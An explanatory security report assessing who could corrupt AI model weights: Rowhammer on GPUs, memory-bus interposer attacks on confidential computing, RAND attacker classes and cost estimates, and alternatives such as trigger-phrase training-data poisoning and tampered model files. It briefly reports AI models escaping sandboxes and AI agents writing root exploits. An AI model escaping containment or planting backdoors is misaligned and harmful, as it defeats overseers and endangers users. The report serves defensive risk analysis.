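NVIDIA's large server accelerators, from the A100 onwards, can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, so two flips in one block would no longer stop every tenant's work. HBM3, the version of the memory on the H100 and later accelerators, also has on-die ECC. But the card's main ECC still repairs only one flip in a block and detects two, and Lin and colleagues expect that three would get past it unnoticed. No one knows whether an attacker can cause even one flip there, let alone three. That could change quickly. On the A6000, better hammering alone raised the flip rate from 16 per gigabyte to more than 114,000 in about a year.

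## What does hands-on access to the server add?

A person who can touch a server can fit a device between its processor and its memory, swap its parts or plug into its maintenance ports. Some of these methods can read or change data even if the memory has no weak cells. In 2025 two research groups published three attacks on the connection between processor and memory. One could alter data, the other two could only read it, and none changed a model's weights. The equipment cost from under 50 euros to about $1,000, but getting to the right server is much harder than buying the equipment.

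### What a person at the machine can do

Most servers have a network port for the auxiliary processor that manages the machine. Eclypsium altered a model's weights remotely through this kind of processor. Someone in the room can plug a cable into the port even if the operator has isolated it from outside networks, though they still need a password or a flaw in the processor's software. A card in an expansion slot can read and write host memory directly, as graphics cards do, unless the IOMMU restricts it.

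An attacker who can swap parts can also install a disk carrying an altered model file, which works if the server loads the file without checking it. They can install memory chips prone to bit flips, so they don't depend on the server already having them. In BadRAM, a 2024 attack, researchers tampered with the small chip from which a computer reads a memory module's size. The processor then treated two addresses as different when both led to the same memory cells, so an attacker could reach protected data through the second address. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of the team work, reports that Intel and AMD have since released software fixes.

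Some of these abilities may not require physical access. According to the University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access*, researchers there have broken Windows defences with an attack that involves the same kind of memory configuration chip. But they tested Windows computers, and AI servers may block changes to the chip.

The 2025 studies used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and carries every signal between them. This works on host memory, which comes in removable modules, but not on GPU memory, because manufacturers solder GDDR6 to the card and build HBM into the same package as the processor. An interposer can therefore reach a model that runs on the CPU, or the code a GPU server keeps in host memory, but not weights in GPU memory.

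On an ordinary server, the provider's administrators don't need hands-on access, because they control the software and can change a weight remotely with an ordinary write. Hands-on access matters more to people who can enter the server room but have no login, and to a provider whose customer has used confidential computing to shut the administrators out.

### What confidential computing protects

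Confidential computing encrypts a tenant's memory with a key that stays inside the processor, so the provider's staff and software see only ciphertext (scrambled data). The protected area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes the aim as protecting the secrecy and integrity of whole virtual machines or GPUs. Intel offers SGX for individual programs and TDX for whole virtual machines, AMD offers SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA offers Confidential Computing for its GPUs. A company could use these to run a private model on rented hardware without showing the weights to the provider.

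The customer also needs to know that the protection is switched on. In a step called attestation, the server sends a report on its hardware and software, signed with a key that only a genuine chip should be able to use. The customer checks the signature before sending anything secret.

Current server processors encrypt memory in a way that depends only on the key, the address and the data:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

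*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, as long as the key stays the same. Someone watching the memory can't decrypt it, but they can recognise repeated ciphertexts and match them against those of values they already know. The older SGX in Intel's PC processors varied the ciphertext on every write, which prevented this.

Intel gave up that protection to encrypt much more memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports an increase from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The smaller amount would hold only about 134 million full-precision weights, far fewer than most language models have. The new design also dropped the checks that would detect whether an attacker had altered memory or replaced new ciphertext with old.

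### Three attacks through the memory slot

| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | Can the device alter data? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Similar to TEE.fail | No | Stole the key that signs SGX attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under 50 euros | Yes | Read and wrote memory that SGX protects |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | No | Stole keys that allow forged SGX and TDX attestation |

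WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only records memory traffic. The researchers built the interposer from second-hand electronics and slowed the traffic enough to capture it. They extracted an attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying that the key "allows any hacker to masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

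The same group then extended the method to DDR5, the memory in newer servers, and called the result TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists Xeon 6 and fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors as affected. Chuang and colleagues assembled the interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and recorded the signals with an outdated logic analyser that was not designed for DDR5.

To use the TEE.fail device, an attacker has to control both the hardware and the software of the host, as the server's owner does. Intel's protections require at least eight memory modules, which have 16 channels between them. The researchers' equipment could monitor only one channel, so they modified the server's operating system to move the data they wanted onto it. A technician who can open the server but has no login couldn't make that change.

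With the stolen key, the researchers could sign a false attestation report for any machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, mentions one forged report that contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. Chuang and colleagues also ran two applications without any protection, one of them a front end for a language model. They passed NVIDIA's attestation without breaking the GPU, by presenting an attestation from a different computer as their own.

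A customer deceived in this way would load a private model onto an unprotected machine, where the operator could copy the weights or change them with ordinary software. TEE.fail could therefore let an attacker alter a model, even though its interposer can't alter anything itself. The researchers didn't go on to alter a model.

Researchers also read secrets directly. From one machine they took a private key belonging to the Secret blockchain network and used it to obtain the network's master key. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the provider's software, but it doesn't stop someone from monitoring the signals outside the chip.

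Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, is the only one of the three whose device can change data. Its interposer behaves normally at first, so it passes the checks that Intel and AMD introduced after BadRAM. Later the attacker flips a switch that makes the interposer send protected addresses to other locations. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that this allows "corruption or replay of encrypted memory". Intel acknowledges that the method gives arbitrary read and write access to memory protected by SGX.

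An attacker with that access could in principle change any weight of a model running inside SGX on a DDR4 server. The researchers extracted protected data as a demonstration, but they didn't attack a model.

Where an attacker can corrupt the ciphertext but can't write chosen data, the damage to a model would be much cruder. The encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes, and changing any part of a block turns all of it into random bits once the processor decrypts it. A block holds four full-precision weights. Each has an even chance of ending up with the top bit of its exponent set, which makes the weight at least 2 in size and usually enormous. The chance that this happens to at least one of the four is

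1 − (1/2)^4 ≈ 0.94

One corrupted block would probably wreck a full-precision classifier, but the attacker couldn't use it to plant a backdoor because they can't choose the block's new values.

Newer servers may also resist Battering RAM. Intel says an optional integrity mode in its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors adds protection against this type of attack. The published attacks on DDR5 show that someone at the machine can read protected memory, but not that they can alter it.

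### What the chip makers leave out

Intel and AMD don't regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel says that if an attacker has physical access, its server memory encryption offers limited secrecy and no protection against altered or replayed data. It says it published this limit in 2021, and it doesn't plan to issue a CVE. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that it plans no mitigation. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, according to Goodin's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025).

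Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on BadRAM and Battering RAM, gives him some support, since it lists snooping on the memory connection among the physical threats that confidential computing promises to stop.

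The companies did state the limit, but it weakens one of the main reasons for buying the product, which is protection from the cloud provider, because the provider has physical access to the server. The product still protects against a remote attacker who has taken over the host's operating system, for example through GPUBreach, and against an administrator who works remotely. Chuang and colleagues advise users of TEEs to make sure they trust their cloud provider.

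The exclusion is unlikely to disappear soon. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel says an update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic.

### Cheap equipment, expensive presence

Equipment used to be a barrier, but a hobbyist can now afford it. Chuang and colleagues give a price of about $170,000 for the equipment in an earlier attack of this kind, citing *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), which demonstrated it. Their own equipment costs less than a hundredth of that, and Battering RAM's interposer costs less than many restaurant meals for two.

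The attack is quick once everything is in place. Schneier's post gives three minutes for TEE.fail and the forum post gives about 15, but neither figure can include the time needed to get into the building.

An intruder in a large data centre would first have to find the right server among thousands. Rack labels don't show which customer's model is running where. That information is in the provider's scheduling software, which a technician may not be allowed to use. To fit an interposer, someone normally has to shut the server down and take out a memory module. The shutdown wipes the memory and may move the customer's work to another server, so the attacker must wait for the model to come back.

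KU Leuven says an attacker with access to the motherboard can carry out Battering RAM "without leaving any trace". It is plausible that the attack leaves no trace in software, but the attacker's circuit board stays under the memory module throughout the attack, and anyone who opens the case could find it. The provider's records may also show an unexplained shutdown.

An attacker who owns the server already has physical access to it. Some services, many of them connected with cryptocurrencies, let anyone add a machine to a network if it passes attestation. Phala, whose software Chuang and colleagues used in their NVIDIA test, comes from this field. A dishonest host can attack the hardware at home and use a key stolen from one machine to make others pass attestation. Since the disclosure, some of these services have begun to check that a machine is in a known data centre, which makes physical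 access harder to get.

An attacker may not always need hands-on access to forge attestation, either. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) cites a paper from the same year on a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the signing key of an older AMD server processor.

### Who gets near a server

The obvious candidates are people who already work at the data centre. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* names cloud employees and IT administrators as likely attackers, and KU Leuven mentions data-centre maintenance staff. Contractors who replace failed parts are in a similar position, because they have a reason to open the case and swapping memory is part of their job. For Battering RAM or TEE.fail, they would also need a program on the server or an accomplice with software access.

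Published security standards put several obstacles in their way. One of the most widely used is SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls from the US standards agency NIST that applies to federal systems and to cloud services that host them. It calls for operators to screen staff, check each person's authorisation at the door, keep entry logs and escort visitors. Maintenance workers without the necessary authorisation must have a qualified supervisor. Operators must also control and record parts entering and leaving.

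These rules work better against a stranger than against an authorised technician. A technician who replaces a memory module under a valid work order breaks no rule that a guard could notice, and a camera may not show an extra board under the new module. The logs do narrow down the suspects afterwards, which strongly deters an employee who can't easily disappear. A criminal group that wants an insider has to find one, win them over and trust them not to report the approach.

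An attacker could avoid the data centre's guards by having someone add a device to a server earlier in the supply chain, at a factory, warehouse, shipper or repair shop. Battering RAM's interposer suits this route because it can behave normally until the attacker switches it on. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe the US National Security Agency intercepting shipments of network equipment and installing its own devices before delivery. SP 800-53 includes inspections for tampering, but checking under every memory module in a delivery of thousands of servers takes a lot of labour.

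A device added to a server before delivery is hard to target at a particular model, because the attacker may know which company ordered the servers but not which servers will run that model. This matters less if the customer is an AI developer that buys whole servers for its own use, since many of those servers may run the same model.

A state can also order a provider in its territory to cooperate. If the tenant doesn't use confidential computing, the provider can make the change in software without opening the server. If the tenant does use it, the provider already has the control of the host's software and the physical access to the machine that TEE.fail requires. A foreign state lacks this authority over the provider, so it has to recruit an insider or tamper with the hardware while it is being shipped to the provider.

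## Which attackers have the resources?

A team of three to five specialists with a few thousand dollars could probably carry out a published attack if the victim runs an open-weight model on a shared machine with vulnerable memory. Teams of that size developed the published attacks. A lone criminal can afford the equipment but would usually lack the skill, although published code is reducing the skill required. State services have their clearest advantage against private models on well-guarded servers, where the attacker must first steal the weights or get past the provider's staff.

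### Low risk or high risk?

The OneFlip researchers have given two different assessments of their attack. In the ethics section of their paper, Li and colleagues conclude that "the practical risk remains low", noting that many companies keep their models confidential and that an attacker may struggle to get a program onto the same physical machine. But Zeng, who led the research, told SecurityWeek that "the practical risk is high if the attacker has moderate resources/knowledge". Johnivan repeated the paper's conclusion in TechRepublic and added that a state-sponsored attacker would be better placed than the average cybercriminal.

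The researchers' two statements partly answer different questions. An ethics section has to justify publication, so Li and colleagues considered how likely the attack was to cause harm overall. Zeng was talking about an attacker who already has some money and skill. In simplified form,

overall risk = P(the attacker meets the conditions) × P(the attack then works)

If one would-be attacker in a hundred could meet the conditions, and the attack then worked nine times in ten, the chance of success would be 0.9 per cent across all would-be attackers but 90 per cent for the one who could meet the conditions. Whether the chance is low or high therefore depends on which attackers are counted.

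However, Zeng also thinks the conditions are easier to meet than the ethics section suggests. He says that large companies such as Meta and Google often train models and then release or sell them, which makes the weights easy to get. The ethics section is about confidential models. Each description is accurate for the models it covers, but neither includes an estimate of how many deployed models are of each kind.

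They differ over co-location in much the same way. Zeng points to clouds where several tenants use the same hardware. The placement experiments support his view for small programs on shared clouds, where a search for co-location cost tens of dollars at most. Such a search doesn't help an attacker whose target has a server to itself.

Zeng's other example is a browser that runs the attacker's code on the same computer or phone as the AI system. There is some support for this. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that flipped bits on mobile devices and from JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, and they note that most consumer systems lack ECC. But they didn't test OneFlip from a browser, and corrupting the model on someone's phone affects only that phone.

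Both assessments leave out the type of memory, so Zeng's "high" rating also assumes that the victim's memory resembles the desktop DDR3 and DDR4 his team tested. That is plausible for an older computer but much less plausible for a large accelerator with HBM.

Johnivan's comparison between states and criminals depends on two further assumptions. He takes co-location to mean physical access to the server, which hardly any criminal has, and he describes the necessary technical knowledge as "high", whereas SecurityWeek quotes Zeng as saying "moderate". Without these assumptions, his comparison shows only that states have more resources, which is true of almost any attack. SecurityWeek also expects states to be more likely than criminals to use the attack, but mainly because criminals want an easy profit. This argument about motives doesn't show that criminals would be unable to carry it out.

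### RAND's five classes of attacker

"Moderate resources" could mean a few hundred dollars or a few million. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research institute RAND Corporation, provides a more definite scale. It divides attacks into five classes by "operational capacity" (OC), from amateur attempts to the most ambitious state operations.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
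|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with broad security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One person with broad security skills | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state cyber service, standard operation | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
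| OC5 | Top state cyber service, highest-priority operation | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public research | Several years | Up to $1 billion |

The classes also differ in what the attacker has before starting. An OC1 attacker begins with nothing, while an OC2 attacker already has some tools and servers for attacks. States in the top two classes can also use legal powers, intercepted communications and people trained to recruit insiders.

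Nevo and colleagues ranked attackers by their ability to steal a frontier model's weights, so applying the classes to corruption is an inference. The figures for people, time and money still apply reasonably well because they describe the attacker. RAND's judgements about which thefts each class could manage don't apply, because corrupting weights is a different task. It may require changing only one bit, but on the right machine and while the model is in use, whereas a thief has to copy a very large file out of a guarded network but can then leave.

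The difference is greatest for an open-weight model. Nobody needs to steal it, so RAND's theft ranking doesn't show who could corrupt it. For a private model, an attacker who wants to make a precise change, such as planting a backdoor, normally has to get the weights first. The theft ranking applies to that step, and the whole attack is then at least as hard as stealing the model.

### Money

Money rules out very few attackers. Consider a OneFlip attack on a small open-weight image classifier that runs from a server's host memory. The attacker needs up to 72 hours on an H100 to search for a usable bit and trigger, a computer to practise on, and a place on the victim's server. Suppose that an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent and that a second-hand desktop with DDR4 memory costs $500. If the search for the victim's server costs $27, as on Cloud Run, the total is

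72 × $3 + $500 + $27 = $743

This is within the OC1 budget. If only one server in 20 had suitable memory and the attacker had to repeat the search for each, the last item would rise to $540 and the total to $1,256. That exceeds OC1's limit but is far below OC2's. A workstation graphics card for practising attacks on GPU memory might add $5,000, still leaving the total under $10,000. The attacker could also rent the card instead.

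The sum leaves out wages, which matter more to a company than to a criminal working for themselves. It also applies only to an attacker who already knows what to do. Developing a new attack costs far more than repeating one. The OneFlip project, for example, had two grants from the US National Science Foundation and support from a cybersecurity programme in Virginia.

### Expertise

Inventing the attacks took most of the expertise. Once the Toronto team had published how GPUThor works, for example, nobody else needed to repeat the research behind it.

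The researchers themselves save effort by reusing published work. For OneFlip, Li and colleagues followed the Blacksmith method. They describe the techniques for finding a particular weight in memory as mature, and say they reproduced them on both of their test machines. The GPUThor team reused the takeover code from GPUBreach, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

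How much skill a newcomer still needs depends on what the public OneFlip code does. The code covers the offline search but not the hammering, so Zeng's description of it fits better than Johnivan's. Johnivan writes that the code automates "the entire process", while Zeng told SecurityWeek that it can automate "much of the attack", such as identifying the bit to flip, once the attacker meets both conditions.

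An attacker would therefore have to combine the search with a working hammering tool, adapt that tool to the victim's memory, and get the chosen weight onto a weak cell. RAND's OC1 and OC2 attackers have broad security skills but seldom know how memory hardware behaves. A memory specialist with OC2's budget could probably carry out the attack on hardware that researchers have already studied, but most people with that budget would first need several months of learning.

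### Time

Zeng told George Mason University that making the change takes "literally only a couple minutes" once the attacker knows the model. Before that, the search can take three days, and mapping weak cells can take hours or days, depending on the memory and the method. An OC1 attacker has only several days, so everything would need to work the first time.

Inventing an attack takes months or years, but not on a scale that only states can manage. The first GPUHammer results appeared in July 2025 and GPUThor in August 2026. If all four GPUThor researchers had worked on nothing else for those 13 months, the labour would have been

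4 × 13/12 ≈ 4.3 person-years

A typical OC3 operation involves ten people working for six months, or five person-years. GPUThor probably took less than 4.3 person-years, since university researchers have other work and the team also produced GPUBreach during that time. But the team started with years of experience that a group of ordinary security professionals would have to acquire or hire.

### Access

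Access is the requirement that varies most from target to target. An attacker can cheaply rent a place on a shared cloud server. A place on a server that a company keeps for itself isn't for sale, so the attacker has to break in, trick someone into running a program, or recruit an employee. Private weights aren't for sale either, and getting them takes the same methods.

Tricking someone into running a program may suit criminals better than searching for a server. The Hacker News notes that GPUThor also works when untrusted code runs on a single-tenant machine. TNW's examples of such code are a downloaded model, a software package that a training program installs, and an AI agent in a sandbox (a restricted area for running untrusted programs). Criminals routinely spread malicious packages, and they don't need to know where the victim's server is to do it. The attacker still has to get the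 program onto a vulnerable card, and may not be able to choose which victims install it.

### Which attackers meet which conditions

The table compares five kinds of attacker, assuming the target is a model on a server that several customers share. The entries are judgements based on the published experiments, since nobody has measured how often real attackers succeed.

| Attacker | Knowledge of the weights | Program on the same machine | Memory that flips | Right bit on a weak cell | Way to present a trigger |
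|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone criminal | Yes for an open-weight model, by download. Unlikely for a private one, which requires a break-in. | Likely on a shared cloud, where attempts are cheap | A matter of luck, unless any victim will do | Unlikely without specialist skill. Possible where public code fits the hardware. | Yes if the service accepts inputs from the public |
| Organised criminal group | Yes for an open-weight model. Sometimes for a private one, through theft or bribery. | Likely, by renting space, using stolen accounts or spreading malicious packages | Can test many servers and keep the vulnerable ones | Possible if the group hires a specialist | Yes for a public service. May need an accomplice for a camera. |
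| Small expert team | Yes for an open-weight model. Unlikely for a private one unless the team also knows how to break into networks. | Likely on a shared cloud, for the same reason as a lone criminal | Can recognise vulnerable hardware quickly | Likely on hardware they know. New hardware may take months. | Same as a lone criminal |
| Insider at the operator or cloud provider | Often, if their job gives them access to the model file | Yes, if their job gives them an account on the server | Knows what hardware is installed, and may be able to swap parts | Needs the same skill as anyone else, unless they can change the weights directly | Often, since they may know what inputs the model receives |
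| State service | Likely even for some private models, through espionage | Likely, and can order a provider in its own territory to cooperate | Can study the same hardware in advance, or tamper with it before delivery | Likely on known hardware, given enough specialists | Likely, since it can send people to the place where the model is used |

The attacker's resources make the least difference to whether bits in memory flip, because that depends on the victim's server. Even with a large budget, an attacker can't remotely make a resistant chip vulnerable. Wealthy attackers can test more servers or develop a better hammering method. They can also get physical access and replace the memory, but that requires different people and carries a much higher risk of arrest.

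RAND places insiders in the same class as crime syndicates. An insider may be acting alone with little money, but their access makes up for that. An administrator who can already write to the model's memory doesn't need Rowhammer. The attack is more useful to an employee with an ordinary account, such as a researcher on a shared cluster, who can run programs there but isn't allowed to change other people's models.

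RAND's scheme has no separate class for a small expert team. The team's budget may be closer to that of OC2, but it may know more about one kind of hardware than many OC3 groups do. In the table, the organised group can gain unauthorised access but may not know how to hammer memory. The team has that skill but may lack access, so a group that hired one or two such specialists would have both.

### Could only a state do it?

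The best evidence against this view is that small teams developed the attacks on commercially available hardware. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) all worked at one university, and the A6000 card they attacked is on general sale. OneFlip lists five authors, starting with Xiang Li, a PhD student. Its test machines used the Intel i7-4790 and i7-8700K, desktop processors released in 2014 and 2017.

Some of these teams have also published their tools, including those for GDDRHammer. If the GPUThor code comes out on 15 November 2026 as planned, attackers will also have a tool for an A6000 with ECC on, but they will still need to prepare the attack on the particular card they are targeting.

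According to TNW, people usually measure how long criminals take to use a new attack from the release of its code rather than its paper. GPUHammer's paper and code were already public when Sims reported on GDDRHammer in 2026, but there were still no reports of Rowhammer attacks outside research. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that criminals can't carry out such attacks, because a backdoor is designed to go unnoticed and an operator could blame a ruined model on a hardware fault.

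Johnivan's example of a state-sponsored attacker with funding from "a small nation or country" also weakens the case that only states could carry out the attack. A small country's cyber service may have no more money for one operation than a large criminal group, to which RAND assigns a budget of up to $1 million. If the small service could carry out the attack, the criminal group probably could too, unless the attack depends on legal powers or diplomatic protection.

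The claim that only states could carry out this attack is much more plausible for a private frontier model on accelerators with HBM. An outsider would have to obtain the weights, reach servers that the developer may not share with anyone, and flip bits in HBM, which every published attempt on a real card has failed to do. RAND's OC5 attackers have expertise years ahead of public research, so one of them might know how to flip bits in HBM, but there is no public evidence that any does. Even a top state service may therefore be unable to do all three remotely.

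### What the researchers did not have to do

University teams had advantages that a criminal would lack. Li and colleagues ran all their experiments in a private environment, where they controlled both the attacker's program and the victim's model. The GPUThor team obtained its results against ECC on its own A6000. Such teams know which memory the victim has and when the model is loaded. They don't have to find the victim, avoid the provider's attention or work around other users' activity. They can also look directly at the memory to see whether the right bit flipped.

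These experiments show that a few skilled people can cause the flips and use them, but not how often the whole attack would succeed against a stranger. Even if each step is fairly easy, the overall chance can be small. Suppose an attacker has to find the victim, stay on the server, have vulnerable memory there, place the right bit and avoid detection. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance, the chance of all five would be

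0.5^5 ≈ 0.03

or about one in 32. An attacker who would accept any victim could keep trying, and might succeed after 32 attempts on average. An attacker after one particular victim may not get that many. The steps aren't really independent either. If the victim's memory doesn't flip, every further attempt on the same server will fail for the same reason.

The security company Kaspersky describes the main danger, a customer renting a graphics chip and using it to take over the provider's systems, as hypothetical. It also calls the results of the three GPU attacks from spring 2026 fairly modest, because they did the most damage on a consumer card, were much less effective on the A6000 and failed when ECC was on. That was a reasonable assessment of those three attacks, but GPUThor has since produced far more bit flips on the A6000 and got past its ECC.

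The researchers also had less control over their machines than the sceptical argument implies. The GPUThor team rented three of its four cards and hammered each for four days in total, on hardware that somebody else managed. A paying customer can therefore cause flips on a commercial provider's cards, at least with ECC off. Researchers have yet to use those flips against another customer, which they can't ethically do without consent.

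### Help from AI systems

Recent AI models have made some kinds of hacking much easier, so they might also reduce the expertise needed for a weight-corruption attack. The clearest evidence is from October 2026, when OpenAI used an unreleased model to look for bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that one group of AI agents found 2,308 possible bugs in 12 hours, and another reproduced 1,724 of them in 30 hours. Other agents then wrote programs that exploited 948 distinct flaws to give an ordinary user root access.

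The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 for each flaw. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) compares this with the $20,000 that Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, has historically paid for one such exploit. $20,000 is twice RAND's OC2 budget, while $1,280 is well within it. The comparison is imperfect because a contest prize isn't a market price and OpenAI's figure is an average over one large run. An attacker who needed only one exploit might not find it for $1,280.

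Individuals have also had results on small budgets. Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* describes how Max Justicz found a severe flaw in software used by Ubuntu, a common version of Linux. He asked GPT-5.6 Sol to look for bugs as bad as one he had found before, and it found this one in two hours. He spent about $5,000 in total to find several exploits. Justicz calls security a hobby, but he is the chief technology officer of a robotics company and already knew the code. His case shows how much AI can speed up a capable person's work, but it is weaker evidence of what a beginner could do.

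These tools could help an attacker meet two of the conditions. Breaking into a company's network could yield a private model's weights, and breaking into a server would give the attacker a place to run a program without renting one. Hackaday reports that Anthropic's Claude wrote a working demonstration of an attack that takes over certain Linux servers remotely, without a login. An attacker who gets root on the model's server with these tools would not need Rowhammer, because root access is enough to overwrite the weights.

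Most of OpenAI's exploits have a more limited effect on a cloud server. They give an ordinary user root access within one operating system, which could expose other tenants if they all share that system through containers. If each tenant has a virtual machine, the attacker gains root only in their own, which a paying customer usually has already. The attacker would still need another way to reach the victim, such as a flaw in the supervising software or a bit flip.

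None of these results involved Rowhammer. According to TNW, the Chinese model Kimi K3 broke out of its sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, in August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. Neither escape needed a hardware flaw. The escapes are evidence of skill with software and networks, but they don't show whether a model could develop or adapt an attack on memory.

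A researcher known as Kate disturbed the power supply of an Nvidia mining card as it started up, which let her unlock memory and processing units that Nvidia had disabled. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reports that she said OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra designed the circuit board for the attack. If so, AI can already help with the electronics of a hands-on attack. But she had physical access to the card, and the attack changed its permanent settings rather than a running model's weights.

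Rowhammer may also be harder to automate than a search for software bugs. OpenAI's agents could test exploits in virtual machines, which are easy to copy and restart, and quickly learn whether they worked. A virtual machine can't reproduce the weak cells of a real chip, so someone developing a hammering method has to try it on physical memory and may wait hours for enough flips to judge the result. Results also differ from chip to chip. An AI system could write the test programs and analyse the measurements, but the number of cards available would limit how fast it learned.

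AI is better suited to the work that remains after a method is public. Adapting published code to a different driver or operating system, or connecting OneFlip's search to an existing hammering tool, is mostly programming. AI could therefore enable more OC2 attackers, who have the money but not the specialist skill, to carry out the attack. Nobody has published a test of how much AI would help them.

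AI companies try to keep their strongest hacking tools away from criminals. Justicz used GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme for people who defend computer systems, and said he only had to upload a photo of his driving licence to join. He also said OpenAI appeared to have since made the programme's model less useful for finding flaws. Fernholz reports that security professionals complain that such limits hold them back while criminals can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. A criminal who wants help adapting public Rowhammer code may therefore need only an open-weight model that is good enough at low-level programming.

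## Would an attacker with these resources choose this attack?

An attacker with these resources would usually choose a different attack, because they can often change a model's behaviour more easily by planting text in its training data, tampering with its file, stealing a password or exploiting a flaw in the software that keeps tenants apart. Corrupting the weights in memory suits someone who needs a change that leaves the stored file intact and disappears when the server restarts. As of October 2026 there appears to be no public report of such an attack outside a laboratory, but a victim could easily mistake one for a hardware fault.

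### Other ways to change a model

| Method | Access needed | Precision | Traces | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupting weights in memory | A program on the same machine, memory that flips and usually a copy of the weights | Anything from a wrecked model to a backdoor, if weak cells are in the right places | None in the model file. Possibly memory errors, crashes and rental records. | Until the server reloads the weights |
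| Poisoned training data | A way to publish text that the developer will collect, or to contribute fine-tuning data | A chosen behaviour after a chosen trigger, in every copy of the model | The documents stay in the training data | As long as the model is in use, though further training may weaken it |
| Tampered model file | An account on a public repository, and a victim who downloads the file | Any change | The altered file and the account that uploaded it | Until the victim replaces the file |
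| Stolen credentials | The password or access key of someone who manages the model | Any change that person could make | Records of logins and file changes, under the employee's name | Until someone notices |
| Failure of isolation between tenants | A program on the same machine, and unpatched software | Any change, if the attacker gets root | The attacker's program and the system's logs, unless the attacker erases them | Until someone notices, if the attacker also alters the file |

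### Poisoned training data

Li and colleagues argue that attacking a running model is more practical than poisoning its training data. They say that a poisoner needs access to the training process, and that the victim can inspect the data and test the finished model before using it. This argument is fair for an image classifier trained on carefully chosen pictures, but weaker for language models, because developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

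An attacker also needs to publish much less than researchers used to think. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

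The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so their share of the training text was

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 per cent

Nobody reading samples of the data is likely to come across them.

Poisoning can also be precise. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, and it rarely switched after a similar-looking phrase. They also poisoned the fine-tuning data of a Llama model with 8 billion weights, which then complied with harmful requests only when they included the trigger.

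The change becomes part of the saved model, so it survives every restart and is present in every copy. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor, but only slowly.

Souly and colleagues put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would need a developer to collect them and not filter them out. The attacker might then wait months for the model to appear and couldn't confine the backdoor to one customer. Poisoning is therefore better suited to affecting everyone who uses a model than to affecting one company's server on a particular day, which a memory attack can do if its other conditions hold.

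### Tampered files and stolen passwords

Anyone can upload a model to a public repository such as Hugging Face, so an attacker could take a popular model, train a backdoor into it and publish the result under a trustworthy-looking name. They could change as many weights as they liked and test the backdoor thoroughly before anyone downloaded it. But the victim has to choose the altered file, and the file remains as evidence that anyone can compare with the original.

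A stolen administrator password is more useful than this attack for targeting a chosen victim. The attacker can log in and replace the model's file, overwrite its weights in memory with an ordinary write, or alter the program that serves it. The provider's records will show the login, but under the name of an employee who may have had a legitimate reason to log in.

The memory attack is also less useful against private models, because planting a backdoor in one normally requires stealing the weights first. An attacker who has broken into the company's storage to copy the weights may be able to change them there too, and then would not need to find the right server and hammer its memory. Rowhammer would still help if the attacker could read the stored weights but not write to them.

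### Failures of isolation

The closest alternative to a memory attack is exploiting a software flaw that lets one customer reach another's data. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, a 2025 article by a cloud security company, describes such a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to a server's GPUs. A customer allowed to run their own container on a shared server could use the flaw to get root access to the host, then steal or change the models of every other customer on that machine. Wiz calls the exploit "stunningly simple", and the flaw received a severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

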